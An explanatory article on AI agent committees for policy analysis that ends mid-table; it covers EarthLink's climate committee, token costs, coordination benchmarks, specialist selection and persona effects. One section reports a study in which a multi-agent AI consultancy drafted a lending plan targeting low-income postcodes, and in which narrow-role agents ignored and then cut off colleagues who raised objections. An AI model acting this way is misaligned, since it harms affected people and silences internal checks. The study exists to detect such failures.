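# Chair-and-specialist AI committees for policy analysis: choosing specialists, merging their reports and checking the result

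## What a chair-and-specialist committee is, and how one works

A chair-and-specialist committee is a group of AI agents that assesses a policy question. One agent, the chair, decides which fields the question touches and writes instructions for a specialist agent in each. The specialists send back reports, which the chair merges into a single document for the person who asked. The arrangement loosely imitates the expert panels that governments convene, in which a chairperson picks the members, tells them what to look at and drafts the findings. Members of a human panel have separate training and careers, but the members of an AI committee are often the same program running under different instructions.

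### Language models, prompts and agents

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or word fragment. By repeating that prediction, it can answer questions, summarise documents and write computer code. The prompt is the text the model receives, which contains the question and any accompanying instructions and documents. The context window is the maximum amount of text, including its own output, that the model can take into account at once, and text outside it has no effect on the answer.

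An agent is a language model with tools and a task. Software around the model lets it take actions such as searching the web or running a program, then adds the result to the prompt so that the model can choose its next step. The more independent agents plan an analysis, program it and revise the results with "limited human oversight", in the words of *Event Recap* (2026), Columbia Climate School's account of a meeting on AI agents in climate research. A committee member may need far less freedom. A specialist that reads a packet of material and returns one report is little more than a model with a careful prompt.

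So a specialist is mostly text. Telling a model that it is an agricultural scientist affects which parts of its training it draws on, so it may write about soil and sowing dates instead of rainfall. The instruction doesn't give it new facts, which have to come from the documents in its prompt or from its tools.

Each member also has its own context window. A specialist starts without the chair's notes, and the chair sees only the specialist's report, not the rest of its work. Separate windows are part of the appeal, since ten agents can together read far more than one window holds. But in the simplest designs, only the chair's instructions and the specialists' reports connect them, so the committee depends heavily on both.

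### The four steps

The work runs through four steps: select, brief, report and merge.

1. Select. The chair reads the question and decides which fields bear on it. If it overlooks a field, no report on that field will exist, and the later steps give the committee little chance to notice the gap.
2. Brief. The chair writes each specialist a brief, meaning the instructions and material from which that specialist will work. A brief can be one line naming a profession, or it can set out the exact question, the period, the region, the evidence to use and the form of the answer.
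3. Report. Each specialist assesses the question from its own field and sends back its findings. A good report carries caveats, the limits a specialist places on its own claims: a small sample, for instance, or a result that holds only for one period.
4. Merge. The chair turns all the reports into one merged assessment. Where a specialist reached a different conclusion from the merged one, that conclusion is a dissent, and the chair has to decide whether the reader will see it.

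The chair carries out three of the four steps. If it misreads the question at the start, the mistake affects whom it consults, what it asks them and how it understands their answers. Designers can limit this effect by letting specialists read each other's reports, allowing the chair to send questions back, or having a person approve the list of fields before any specialist starts. The basic design has none of these features, and a committee that one research group has built for climate policy follows it closely.

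### EarthLink's climate-impact committee

EarthLink is a system of agents that takes a request in ordinary language and carries out a climate analysis, from the plan to the written findings. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) presented it in *EarthLink* as a copilot for Earth scientists. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory leads the project. A 2026 preprint on the same system, *A Self-Evolving AI Agent System Accelerating the Understanding of Climate Change*, has a long technical supplement. The committee works at the last stage of EarthLink's analysis, so its input depends on all the earlier stages.

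Before the committee starts work, a planning agent drafts several plans for the analysis, and a second agent combines them. A coding agent then writes programs and runs them on observations and on CMIP6, the shared archive of simulations from the world's climate-modelling groups. An image-analysis agent describes each figure the programs produce, and a summarising agent turns the descriptions into a scientific report. The committee's specialists therefore see the climate data only through a summary of descriptions of figures.

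Guo and colleagues illustrate the committee with the topic "Agricultural Development in the Moscow Region from 2041 to 2060". The chair first retrieves background from EarthLink's Knowledge Library. In the 2026 version, this library holds verified plans from earlier analyses and software documentation, and agents can also search the web. To find relevant items, the system converts the query and every stored item into lists of numbers and compares them for similarity. It passes on at most three items, each with a similarity score above 0.5 out of a maximum of 1.

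Old analysis plans and software manuals are useful to an agent planning a climate calculation, but they look less useful for working out what will happen to farms around Moscow. The committee's knowledge of agronomy probably comes mostly from web search and from the training of the foundation model, the language model on which the agents run. Guo and colleagues credit the 2025 system's narratives about particular sectors to "the general knowledge of its underlying foundation model".

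The chair uses this background to decide which fields the topic needs. For Moscow, Guo and colleagues name two members, an "Environmental Scientist" and an "Agricultural Scientist". The full committee is larger, because in their implementation the chair always creates ten specialists, which they call sub-expert agents, whether the topic is narrow or broad.

The chair then writes a prompt for each of the ten specialists. Guo and colleagues don't print these prompts, which makes the design harder to copy. Readers can't tell whether the chair asked the agricultural scientist about grain yields, farm incomes or soil, or whether it told the environmental scientist not to discuss crops.

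In the 2025 version, the specialists received the written climate report. The 2026 supplement also gives them the figures, so a specialist can look at a temperature curve as well as another agent's description of it. Each specialist works out what the projected changes mean for its field. It then returns a text that interprets and explains them, along with a numerical evaluation that counts as either positive or negative for the field.

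The developers call that second part "quantitative", which could mislead, because the committee doesn't run a crop model. For now, the number is a language model's judgement about which way things will go. Guo and colleagues list specialised impact models, the kind that would calculate a change in harvest from a change in temperature and rain, among their future work.

Last, the chair merges the ten reports into a structured assessment that summarises the main findings, marks where the specialists agree and disagree, and names the key uncertainties. In Guo and colleagues' example of disagreement, an agronomist might count a longer growing season as a gain while an environmental scientist warns of greater water stress. Both can be right, since both effects can follow from the same warming. A planner near Moscow would want to know whether there will be enough water to use the extra weeks, and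 to answer that the chair has to connect the two reports rather than just list them. EarthLink can also reduce the verdicts to a single score between −1 and 1, though its developers regard the detailed report as the real output.

The 2025 system ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, with different modules using different models. The 2026 system uses GPT-5 for every module, so the chair and all ten specialists are the same model with different prompts. According to the supplement, some agents also have their own setting for temperature, a parameter that controls how random a model's output is. The coding agent's is 0.3, to make its code reproducible. The chair and the specialists have no setting of their own, so they run at the default of 1.0. Two runs on the same question may therefore produce different lists of specialists, and a user who runs the committee only once will not see the difference.

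The other feature is a lack of checking. Elsewhere in EarthLink, agents inspect each other's work repeatedly. One agent rejects empty files and broken data and sends them back with reasons, for up to ten rounds, and another criticises the figures for up to five. The committee's published workflow runs straight from chair to specialists to assessments to final report. It has no step where specialists read each other's assessments or the chair returns a report with a query. Part of the reason may be that a weak argument about water stress is harder to test for than an empty file.

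EarthLink does merge competing documents at one other point, and the supplement gives a worked example. The task was to judge how well climate models reproduce the different types of El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. One candidate plan had a clear threshold for telling the types apart and a sensible weighted ranking, but its definition of an El Niño event was too simple and it left the long-term warming trend in the data. A second plan removed the trend and required the warming to persist for five consecutive overlapping three-month seasons, but its threshold for separating the types was weak. The merging agent combined the first plan's threshold and ranking with the second plan's event definition and trend removal.

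That is a good merge, and an expert can see why, but it is an easier job than the committee's. All the candidate plans answer the same request, a climate scientist can say which component is better, and the agent's instructions are to keep the strong parts and discard the weak ones. The committee's ten specialists each answer a different question. A chair that merged their reports the same way might discard the water-stress warning as the weak part of an otherwise encouraging set of findings.

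### What the evaluations covered

Guo and colleagues tested the 2025 system, EarthLink, on 36 tasks. Five climate scientists scored the experimental plan, the code, and the presentation of results in figures and accompanying text on a scale from 1 to 5, with three independent reviewers for each task. A score of 4 or more meant that the output was useful in practice and comparable to a junior researcher's work, though perhaps inefficient or unpolished. EarthLink reached that level on 16 tasks, or 44 percent. It did best on planning, followed by coding and then figures.

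Guo and colleagues call an average score above 4 "expert-level" in their methods section, but in their results they treat 4 as the threshold for a junior researcher's work. The tasks were also mostly at the easy end, with 23 of the 36 at the simplest of five levels of difficulty, such as comparing simulated rainfall with observed rainfall. Six asked for a diagnosis of mechanisms and six for more complex reasoning. One, narrowing the range of projected temperature trends in Africa, counted as a semi-open problem of the kind that comes up in policy assessment. No tasks were at the fifth level, fully open problems.

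None of the 36 tasks used the committee. The rubric has no criterion for whether the chair picked the right fields, whether a specialist's verdict followed from the climate report, or whether the merged assessment represented the reports fairly. The criteria under its third heading, which includes the word "synthesis", cover labelled axes, agreement between text and figures, and readable prose. Guo and colleagues describe the impact analysis as "illustrative" and place it among the questions for which no correct answer is available to score against. The result of 16 out of 36 therefore applies to climate data analysis and is not a success rate for the committee.

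That result is also old, since the models behind it have been replaced. The abstract of *A Self-Evolving AI Agent System Accelerating the Understanding of Climate Change* reports newer results, with more than 900 expert scores and performance comparable to that of junior scientists "across core research tasks", including diagnosing bias in climate models and projecting future climate. Those tasks also come before the committee's work. The supplement's pages on impact estimation explain the workflow and show sample output for agriculture, energy, insurance and the environment, but include no scores. The supplement's detailed evaluation cases cover subjects such as seasonal rainfall, ocean heat and constrained temperature projections.

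Better upstream work does help the committee, because all ten specialists rely on the same climate report. Guo and colleagues warn of "plausibly wrong" results, where code runs without error but produces bad science because an agent has misread the request. If the report contained such an error, all ten specialists could accept it and agree on a wrong conclusion.

The public code may not include the committee, so anyone who plans to run it from that code should check first. The documentation in OpenEarthLab's *EarthLink*, the project's code repository, lists five agents that respectively screen requests, plan, prepare the data, run the diagnostics and interpret the images, but it lists no chair or sub-experts. A team that wants the committee may have to build it from the published description and write the missing prompts itself.

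### Other systems with a lead agent, and who wants them

The Virtual Lab, which Swanson and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, gives the chair's job to a "principal investigator" agent, named after the scientist who heads a research group. A human researcher sets the project. The principal investigator then chooses scientist agents from different specialities and leads them through meetings, where a critic agent looks for faults. Unlike EarthLink's specialists, these agents read and respond to each other's contributions. The researchers used the system to design nanobodies, small antibody fragments, against newer variants of the virus that causes COVID-19, and then tested the designs in a physical laboratory. The laboratory stage is the most important difference for policy work, because it shows within weeks whether a nanobody binds to its target, and nobody can run a corresponding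 test on an assessment of Moscow's farms in 2050.

*ClimateAgent* (2025) is closer to EarthLink in subject but further from it in design. It too has lead agents with others under them, but it divides the work by stage. The lead agents plan and coordinate, while the others fetch data and write code. *ClimateAgent* reports that the system completed all 85 real-world tasks its developers had assembled, on droughts, heat waves, tropical cyclones and similar subjects. It scored 8.32 for report quality, against 6.27 for the coding assistant GitHub Copilot and 3.26 for a GPT-5 baseline. These are strong results for a system in which each agent hands a finished piece to the next. A committee divides the work by field of knowledge, so its members can hand back pieces that do not fit together. The scores don't measure how well a lead agent handles that problem, or whether a committee does better than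 one well-equipped agent.

Much of this work is intended for policymakers. *ClimateAgent* says that climate scientists and policymakers "urgently need timely, data-driven information" for cutting emissions and adapting to warming. Guo and colleagues suggest using EarthLink's reports for climate risk assessment, energy and agricultural planning, environmental policy and public health. As an example of how slow manual work can be, they cite the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose assessments take thousands of scientists several years or more. Support for "adaptive decision-making", in which plans change as evidence comes in, was also on the agenda at the 2026 meeting that Columbia Climate School reported, which researchers, engineers, students and people from industry attended. In all these cases, researchers and developers attribute the demand to policymakers, which is weaker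 evidence than a ministry asking for such a committee or using one.

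## Deciding whether a committee is worth using

A team can use a language model on a policy question in three ways: give the question to one agent, give it to that agent several times in separate runs and compare or pool the answers, or set up a committee. In published comparisons, several agents under a coordinator have had anywhere from half to nearly double the success rate of a single agent, depending mostly on the task.

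### What the three options cost

Providers charge for language models by the token, a word or piece of a word that the model reads or writes. A single agent uses the fewest tokens because it reads the material only once. It also keeps everything in one context window, so it can notice if its paragraph on irrigation contradicts its paragraph on hydropower. But the window holds a limited amount of text, and one run can't show whether a second would have reached the same answer.

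Running one model several times costs several times as much as running it once, but it needs no chair and almost no design work. If four runs predict that harvests will fall and a fifth predicts that they will rise, the user learns how uncertain the answer is. Agreement among the runs is weaker evidence than it looks, because runs of one model tend to repeat the same mistakes.

A committee usually uses more tokens than the alternatives. Suppose a climate report is 10,000 tokens long and each of ten specialists writes 2,000 tokens about it. The specialists read 100,000 tokens and write 20,000, and the chair has to read those 20,000 before it starts the merged assessment. One agent reading the report and writing a short assessment would use about a tenth of the total. Adding members also raises the total even when each member uses fewer tokens. In the app-building tasks of *When the Mythical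 Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), tokens per agent were lowest at around eight agents, while the total kept rising.

A fair test therefore compares the committee with a single-agent baseline, in which one agent gets the same question, documents, tools and total budget. With the committee's 140,000 tokens, one agent could read the climate report, search for crop studies, write a draft, criticize it and rewrite it several times. The team could also split the same budget across ten separate runs. If the committee beats only one quick run, its advantage may come from the extra tokens, which the team could use in simpler ways.

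Anthropic's 2025 research system, built on its Claude models, shows the problem. *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published that June, describes a lead agent that sends sub-agents to search in parallel and then combines their findings. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*, a Claude Opus 4 lead agent with sub-agents running on the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 percent in internal tests graded by another language model.

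However, a multi-agent system uses about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while a single agent uses about four times as many, according to Anthropic figures reported by Constellation Research, a firm of technology analysts. The winning system therefore used nearly four times as many tokens as its rival. Anthropic also found that token use alone explained about 80 percent of the differences in performance, so the 90.2 percent figure is weak evidence of what the division of labour added.

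Dividing the work did help in one of Anthropic's examples, quoted by the software developer Willison (2025). The task was to list the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500 share index. The multi-agent system split the job among sub-agents and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one item at a time, and failed. The job consists of dozens of lookups that don't affect each other. Policy judgements can seldom be split into independent parts like this, although the reading behind them often can.

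### Central coordination on a matched budget

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, set out to remove the difference in budget. They compared five arrangements:

- a single agent;
- independent agents, whose outputs the system simply joins together;
- centralised agents, who work under a coordinator;
- decentralised agents, who debate as equals;
- a hybrid, with a coordinator and some direct contact between members.

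The centralised arrangement is the closest to a chair with specialists. Kim and colleagues tested all five arrangements with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a scoring method). That made 260 combinations instead of 270, because one model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks. They kept the prompts and tools the same throughout, and gave the single agent extra rounds of reasoning to make up for having no helpers.

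| Task | One agent succeeds | With a coordinator | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 35% | 63% | +80.8% |
| Finding information on the web (BrowseComp-Plus) | 32% | 32% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks (Workbench) | 63% | 62% | −1.2% |
| Fixing software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | 52% | 51% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34% | 28% | −19.2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 57% | 28% | −50.3% |

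Records of individual runs help explain the extremes. In a typical financial task, one sub-agent read regulatory news, another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations, and the coordinator combined their findings. A single agent working through the same sources in sequence didn't examine any of them in enough depth. In the Minecraft task, one agent looked up a recipe, moved the ingredients and crafted the object in three steps. The coordinated team gave one member the recipe and another the inventory, which everyone could already see, and used up its budget on messages.

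The financial task looks a lot like a policy committee's work and is the best evidence for using a committee. But every multi-agent arrangement did well on it. Even the independent agents, which never communicated, beat the single agent by 57 percent, so most of the gain came from splitting up the search, and the coordinator added less. The questions also had answers that a grader could check, unlike a forecast for 2050.

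The budgets may not have been equal either. Kim and colleagues report a matched average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, but they also report that centralised systems produced 21.5 successes per thousand tokens against the single agent's 67.7, at almost the same overall success rate. These figures are inconsistent if the systems used the same number of tokens. Perhaps the match covers reasoning but not the messages between agents, in which case the coordinated systems had the larger budget and the table overstates how well they would do on an equal one.

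Kim and colleagues offer the rule of thumb that adding agents tends to hurt once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 percent of tasks. The rule held for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark in the software and command-line tests. It is more useful as a warning against adding agents than as a reason to add them, since a single agent succeeded on only 34 percent of the command-line tasks and adding a coordinator still made results worse. The effect that produces the threshold also does not hold up under the strictest statistical check, which supports only the finding that teams do well on the tasks a single agent does well.

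A policy team can't apply the 45 percent figure directly, because most of its questions have no answer key. It can start with a single agent, have someone who knows the subject read the result, and stop if the result is good enough. Kim and colleagues' best models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models are stronger, so if the rule is right, it now favors a single agent on more tasks than it did in 2025.

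The same study reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised ones 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, from the logs, of the extra work that coordination failures cause, not of how many more wrong answers the agents gave. Failure rates on finished tasks differed much less. On average, the single agent failed 53 percent of the time, the centralised system 54 percent and the independent agents 63 percent.

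Kim and colleagues say the coordinator amplifies errors less because it checks the sub-agents' reasoning against each other before combining their results. EarthLink's chair has no step for sending a report back to a specialist, so a team that copies that design may not get the benefit of a coordinator that works with its sub-agents over several rounds.

The study is less useful for judging repeated runs of one agent, because its independent agents split a single budget and nobody voted on their outputs or compared them. Kim and colleagues do cite earlier work in which debate between agents did not reliably beat a model that answers several times and keeps the most common answer.

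Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) offers another comparison, in which agents searched open-source software for security flaws. Independent agents, each assigned its own section of code, found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens. A group of 45 agents that coordinated through a shared forum found 266 using 27 million, but about half of those were outside the code assigned to the independent agents. Anthropic judged the two methods comparable per token within that code, and most of the group's advantage came from its freedom to choose where to search.

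### A diagnostic panel with and without its panel

Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator has one of the most impressive results of any AI panel. Given a few sentences about a patient from a difficult *New England Journal of Medicine* case, it asks questions and orders tests until it commits to a diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), which accompanied a paper in *Science* that October, reports that it was right in 83 percent of cases, against 36 percent for physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and the physicians 47 percent. These were simulations that didn't measure what happened to patients, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out, and a hospital study is to follow.

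Anyone deciding whether to build a panel needs to compare it with the same model working alone. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for an earlier version of the system. OpenAI's o3 model alone diagnosed 78.6 percent of cases correctly and ordered care costing $7,850 per case. With the panel on its most accurate setting, it reached 85.5 percent at $7,184. The physicians in the study averaged 20 percent, so the panel accounted for only about seven of the full system's roughly 65-percentage-point lead over them. *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases* (Yesil, 2026), a physician's note on the later version, also attributes most of the system's performance to the underlying model.

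The panel did more to reduce cost. On a cheaper setting it scored 79.9 percent, about the same as o3 alone, and the bill for care fell to $2,397. Its designers had aimed for this saving by giving one role the job of objecting to expensive tests that would reveal little. The bill covers tests and visits but not computing, so this isn't a comparison at equal computing budget.

Even the seven-point gain may overstate the panel's benefit. The solo model's prompt covered little beyond how to order tests and ask questions. The full system also pooled several responses, which a team can do without a panel. The average gain across a range of models was larger, at 11 points, but that comparison used the same minimal prompt.

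MAI-DxO also isn't much of a committee in the sense used here. A single model plays all five roles, which are jobs in a procedure: one keeps a ranked list of possible diseases, one picks tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one watches costs and one checks for consistency. DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese account of the *Science* paper, describes a patient who kept falling, bruised easily and was losing teeth. GPT-5 on its own pursued nerve disorders. The panel connected the bleeding gums with past stomach surgery and a diet low in fruit, tested for vitamin C and found scurvy. It's a good example, but the researchers picked it. Before setting up ten specialists, a policy team could add "now argue against your leading conclusion" to a single agent's prompt and see how much of the gain that produces.

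### Limits that belong to no single field

Dividing a question among agents can also make the output less aligned, which an accuracy score won't pick up. "Aligned" here means only that the output follows the rules of conduct Anthropic publishes for its models. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared a simulated consultancy with a single agent, both running on Claude Opus 4.1. In the consultancy, AI managers, specialists and interns exchanged emails and produced a proposal for a client. For the tasks, the researchers wrote ten business requests modelled on cases in which US federal agencies had reprimanded companies, and added two software projects.

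On a scale from 0 to 1, the consultancy scored 0.55 higher than the single agent on meeting the business goal and 0.48 lower on ethics. Human raters who didn't know which system had written each proposal also scored organisations lower on ethics, with an average of 0.38 compared with 0.72 for single agents. Single agents refused more often, but about 78 percent of their lead on ethics remained after Shen and colleagues removed the refusals.

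In one request, a bank wanted 25 percent more profit from consumer lending and noted that poorer and minority customers paid the most in fees. The single agent declined to target them and proposed fairer products. The organisation proposed finding postcodes with household incomes below $45,000 and added a plan for documenting the bank's legal defence.

Shen and colleagues read the agents' messages to find out why. Agents with broad roles raised objections, while those with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, carried on with their tasks. Some of the narrow agents ignored the objectors' emails and then stopped writing to them. EarthLink's specialists don't email each other, so they can't cut a colleague off in this way, but their roles are narrow by design. If a policy must not leave the poorest households worse off, an energy specialist and a tax specialist may each treat that as someone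 else's concern.

The result depends heavily on the model. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the consultancy's ethical gap shrank to 0.045 and its business advantage to 0.062, although the ethical gap stayed as wide as before in one software project, a news recommender. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 showed no general gap, because the single agents scored poorly on ethics too. A committee doesn't always behave worse than one agent, but it may behave badly even when each of its agents behaves well alone, so it needs its own test.

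### Naming a chief executive

Appointing a chair may not settle who is responsible for the work as a whole. Anthropic tried something similar when it set groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. One version of the prompt told the agents to form teams, another prescribed the types of team, and a third made one agent chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it. The choice of prompt made little difference. All the games were bad, with baffling interfaces and a pace no human could follow.

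This experiment is weak evidence about policy analysis. When every game fails, the test can't show whether one way of organising agents is better than another. The agents were also editing shared code, where one agent's change can break another's work, a risk that specialists writing separate reports don't face. And a game has to be fun, which Anthropic says models are poor at judging. The experiment does suggest that a title adds little by itself, so a chair is worth using only if the briefs it writes and the way it uses the reports improve the analysis.

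### A rule, and two cases

A single agent is the better starting point. A committee is worth using only if the question divides into parts that specialists can answer separately, and either the material is too large for one context window or someone needs a record of what each field concluded.

A team can check whether the parts of the work are independent by writing each specialist's question on its own line. If one question can't be answered until another has been, the work is sequential, as in the Minecraft task, and should go to one agent. Sometimes the team can remove the dependency by fixing a shared assumption, such as one population forecast for all the specialists.

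If the documents fit in one context window, splitting them among agents can lead to worse decisions. In Anthropic's tests, groups whose members each held some of the facts made worse choices than one agent that held them all. If only the reading is too much for one agent, sub-agents can search and summarise the documents and leave the judgement to a single agent. This keeps most of what worked in the financial task.

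None of these experiments tested the benefit of keeping a separate record for each field, so the case for it rests on reasoning. A single agent can write a section headed "Agriculture", but it does so with the energy evidence and its own emerging conclusion in view. A specialist writes its report before the chair merges the reports, so an official in the agriculture ministry can check that report alone and then see how the chair used it.

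A small budget and a requirement that applies to the whole question, such as fairness to poor households, are both reasons to use one agent rather than a committee. If the main worry is that the answer might change from one run to the next, running one agent several times will show whether it does and costs less than a committee.

A health ministry might want to know how hotter summers will affect hospitals, care homes, schools and railways by 2040. Four specialists can each study one sector independently if they share a climate projection. The guidance, building surveys and research for all four sectors could easily exceed one agent's context window, and officials in each sector will want to check their own part. It is therefore worth testing a committee of these four specialists against a single agent with the same budget. The chair will have to look for problems that the separate reports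 miss, such as all four sectors needing more electricity on the same heatwave afternoon.

Suppose a finance ministry is designing a carbon tax to fund a household rebate, on the condition that no low-income group loses money. The tax rate determines the revenue, which determines the rebate, which determines who loses money. If a low-income group loses, the rate may have to change. Because these steps depend on each other and the supporting papers run to only 80 pages, one agent should do the whole analysis, with a tool for the arithmetic and the low-income condition stated in its prompt. The ministry can run it five times. If the runs recommend very different rates, an economist should find out which assumption changed before anyone considers adding specialists.

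## Choosing the specialists: how many and how different

The health ministry named four sectors in its question about hotter summers, so the chair had little to choose. Most policy questions don't list the sectors to cover. A chair asked about farming near Moscow in 2050 has to decide whether water, soils, energy, trade, rural labour and land law matter, and which deserve their own specialist.

### Three ways to draw up the list

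The simplest method is to let the model choose the specialists. EarthLink's chair does this, although it has to fill ten places whatever the question. In *Social Chain of Thought* (Coburn, Sanner and Silver, 2026), a model reads a short description of a patient and invents a panel of five specialists for that case. Each specialist then rates its own relevance. These ratings can show that the panel doesn't need one of its members, but not that it lacks, say, a toxicologist, because only specialists already on the panel are rated.

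Free choice adapts to the question and takes almost no effort, but the list may change from one run to the next. A fixed checklist removes that variation. *AI-Augmented Deliberative Committee*, a 2026 competition entry that assesses urban policy proposals in Chicago, always uses the same seven experts. They cover public finance, urban economics, community organising, sports and entertainment, environmental sustainability, political strategy, and youth and education. The sports analyst makes sense because the proposals include stadium deals, but would add little to an assessment of a plan for new flats. The panel also has no housing specialist or transport planner. A checklist suits an office that repeatedly gets the same kind of question and can add a field whenever it finds one missing.

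The most elaborate method is to map the question's subjects and how they depend on each other. *S-DAG*, by Dong, Lin and colleagues, does this with a directed acyclic graph, a diagram whose one-way arrows never form a loop. One example question is how much more light a telescope gathers than the human eye. The method gives mathematics a weight of 0.4, physics 0.35, biology 0.2 and engineering 0.05, and then deletes engineering. Arrows run from subjects with lower weights to those with higher weights, so the agent for a supporting subject works first and passes its answer on.

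Dong and colleagues trained a small neural network to produce the map, using exam questions that a language model had labelled with subjects and weights. On questions from three exam benchmarks, their system averaged 59.7 percent correct, compared with 53.5 percent when a language model produced the map directly. Linking every agent to every other lowered the score to 57.3 percent and more than doubled the running time.

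A policy office has no archive of labelled questions on which to train such a network, and the gain may be modest anyway, since one larger general model, Qwen2.5 72B, scored 60.1 percent on the same questions by itself. The arrows are still useful, and a chair can write them out in a few lines of text. Near Moscow, the agronomist needs to know how much irrigation water there will be, so the water specialist should report first. If the arrows form a loop, as they would for the finance ministry's carbon tax, one agent should probably handle the question.

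### Fields that nobody chose

Suppose the Moscow chair picks specialists in agronomy, water, soils and energy but none in rural labour. No specialist points out that the region may have too few workers to use a longer growing season. The chair merges the reports, marks where they agree and lists the uncertainties in them. Nothing in the merged assessment shows that labour is missing, so readers will notice only if they think of it themselves, whereas a bad report would at least give them some text to check.

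A person can review the list in a few minutes, before any specialist starts work. The reviewer should also see the fields the chair considered and rejected, with a reason for each, because it's easier to question a stated rejection than to notice a missing field. The office can also run the selection step five times and show the reviewer every field that came up even once, since a committee loses more from a missing field than from an extra one, which the reviewer can cross out. When Dong and colleagues prepared their training data, they asked the labelling model three times and kept only the subjects that appeared consistently, which makes sense when the goal is clean data.

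The reviewer will have blind spots too, so it helps to choose someone who knows the region or has run a similar policy. The chair could also catch omissions later by asking each specialist which absent field would be most likely to overturn its conclusion. Coburn and colleagues' procedure has a similar step in its last round, when every agent names dangerous diagnoses that the group may have missed. The merged assessment should list the chosen and rejected fields so that readers can object.

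### Whether affected groups belong on the panel

The Chicago system has eight simulated residents as well as seven experts. The designer calls the residents "digital doubles" and built them from census figures on income, housing tenure, commuting, education and occupation in neighbourhoods such as Pilsen and Englewood. The agents score a proposal from 1 to 10 on impact, fiscal responsibility and sustainability, then see each other's scores and argue before giving final verdicts.

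The people a policy affects know things that experts overlook, such as which bus the night shift depends on. They also have a claim to say which trade-offs they would accept, which no technical specialist can settle for them. A simulated resident has neither this knowledge nor this claim. The census gives the share of renters in Pilsen but not their views on a stadium, so the model has to fill those in from its training. A single persona also can't represent both renters and homeowners, and rising property values may hurt one household while enriching its neighbour.

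It's better to have one specialist cover the effects on different groups. That specialist's brief would name the groups, and its documents would include real consultation responses, surveys and complaints. Simulated residents can still suggest questions to put to real ones, but their scores shouldn't count alongside the experts' scores. Otherwise, an official could claim that a neighbourhood supported a policy when nobody had asked the people who live there.

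### What a job title adds

Specialists can differ in four ways: the job title in the prompt, the documents they read, the tools they can run, and the underlying model. The job title is the easiest to change, but recent tests suggest that it does little for accuracy and sometimes harms it.

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports that even the shortest expert persona lowered accuracy from 71.6 to 68.0 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. On open-ended tasks, detailed personas improved results in five of eight categories, including science and extracting information from a text, but worsened them in coding, mathematics and the humanities. One possible explanation is that a persona pushes the model towards following instructions at the expense of recalling facts.

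*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) found that expert roles made answers deeper but less clear. Roles slightly raised the overall score in medicine (from 4.39 to 4.46) and psychology. Prompts without a role scored best in finance, law, science and technology, which make up much of a policy committee's work. The chair should therefore not assume that a report contains more expertise because it sounds like an expert wrote it.

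Most tests have found little or no benefit from using titles to make a group's members less alike. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) drew groups of ten from a library of 20 personas and found no relation between the variety in a group and its performance. In *MARS* (2025), where reviewer agents comment on another agent's answer, the only gain from personas was a marginal one on MMLU. Reviewers with an aggressive persona often criticised correct answers, which could lead the system to change them. *Collective Intelligence or Collective Error?* (2026) found a small improvement from roles, but in groups that already mixed different models and behaviours.

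A more direct test is to measure error correlation, the degree to which specialists err in the same direction on the same questions. A value of 0 means their errors are unrelated, and 1 means they always err together. Coburn and colleagues measured it between agents running on the same model, Qwen-2.5-32B. The correlation was 0.690 for agents with the same medical speciality as a persona and 0.648 for agents with different ones, so changing the speciality made little difference to which cases an agent got wrong.

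In *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (2026), making personas more distinct had a larger effect, lowering the correlation from 0.461 to 0.388. The more distinct personas were also less accurate individually, and the two sets had similar group scores of 75.3 and 76.0 percent.

It may help more to give an agent a different job. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026), a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert judged whether a set of documents supported a claim. All three ran on GPT-5.5 Chat and read the same documents. The advocate's and the domain expert's errors had a correlation of 0.86. The skeptic, which looked for contradictions and gaps, sometimes differed much more. Its errors had a correlation with the advocate's of 0.29 on one set of Wikipedia claims, but 0.98 on another. Rewriting the prompts left many errors in place, with 49 of 120 test questions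 answered wrong under the original prompts and all seven alternatives.

### The arithmetic of overlap

The effective number of specialists is the number of independent specialists who would give as much information as the correlated ones at hand. Suppose *n* specialists each estimate the same quantity, such as the change in wheat yield, and the chair averages the estimates. Each estimate has an error with variance *v*, a measure of how widely the errors spread, and every pair of errors has correlation *r*.

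Adding up the errors gives *n* variances of *v* and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *rv*. Averaging divides the total by *n*², so the average has variance

*v* × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

The average of *m* independent specialists would have variance *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Ten specialists with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8 independent ones. As *n* grows, *m* approaches 1/*r*, so at that correlation even a thousand specialists would be worth less than two.

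| Error correlation | 3 specialists | 5 specialists | 10 specialists | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
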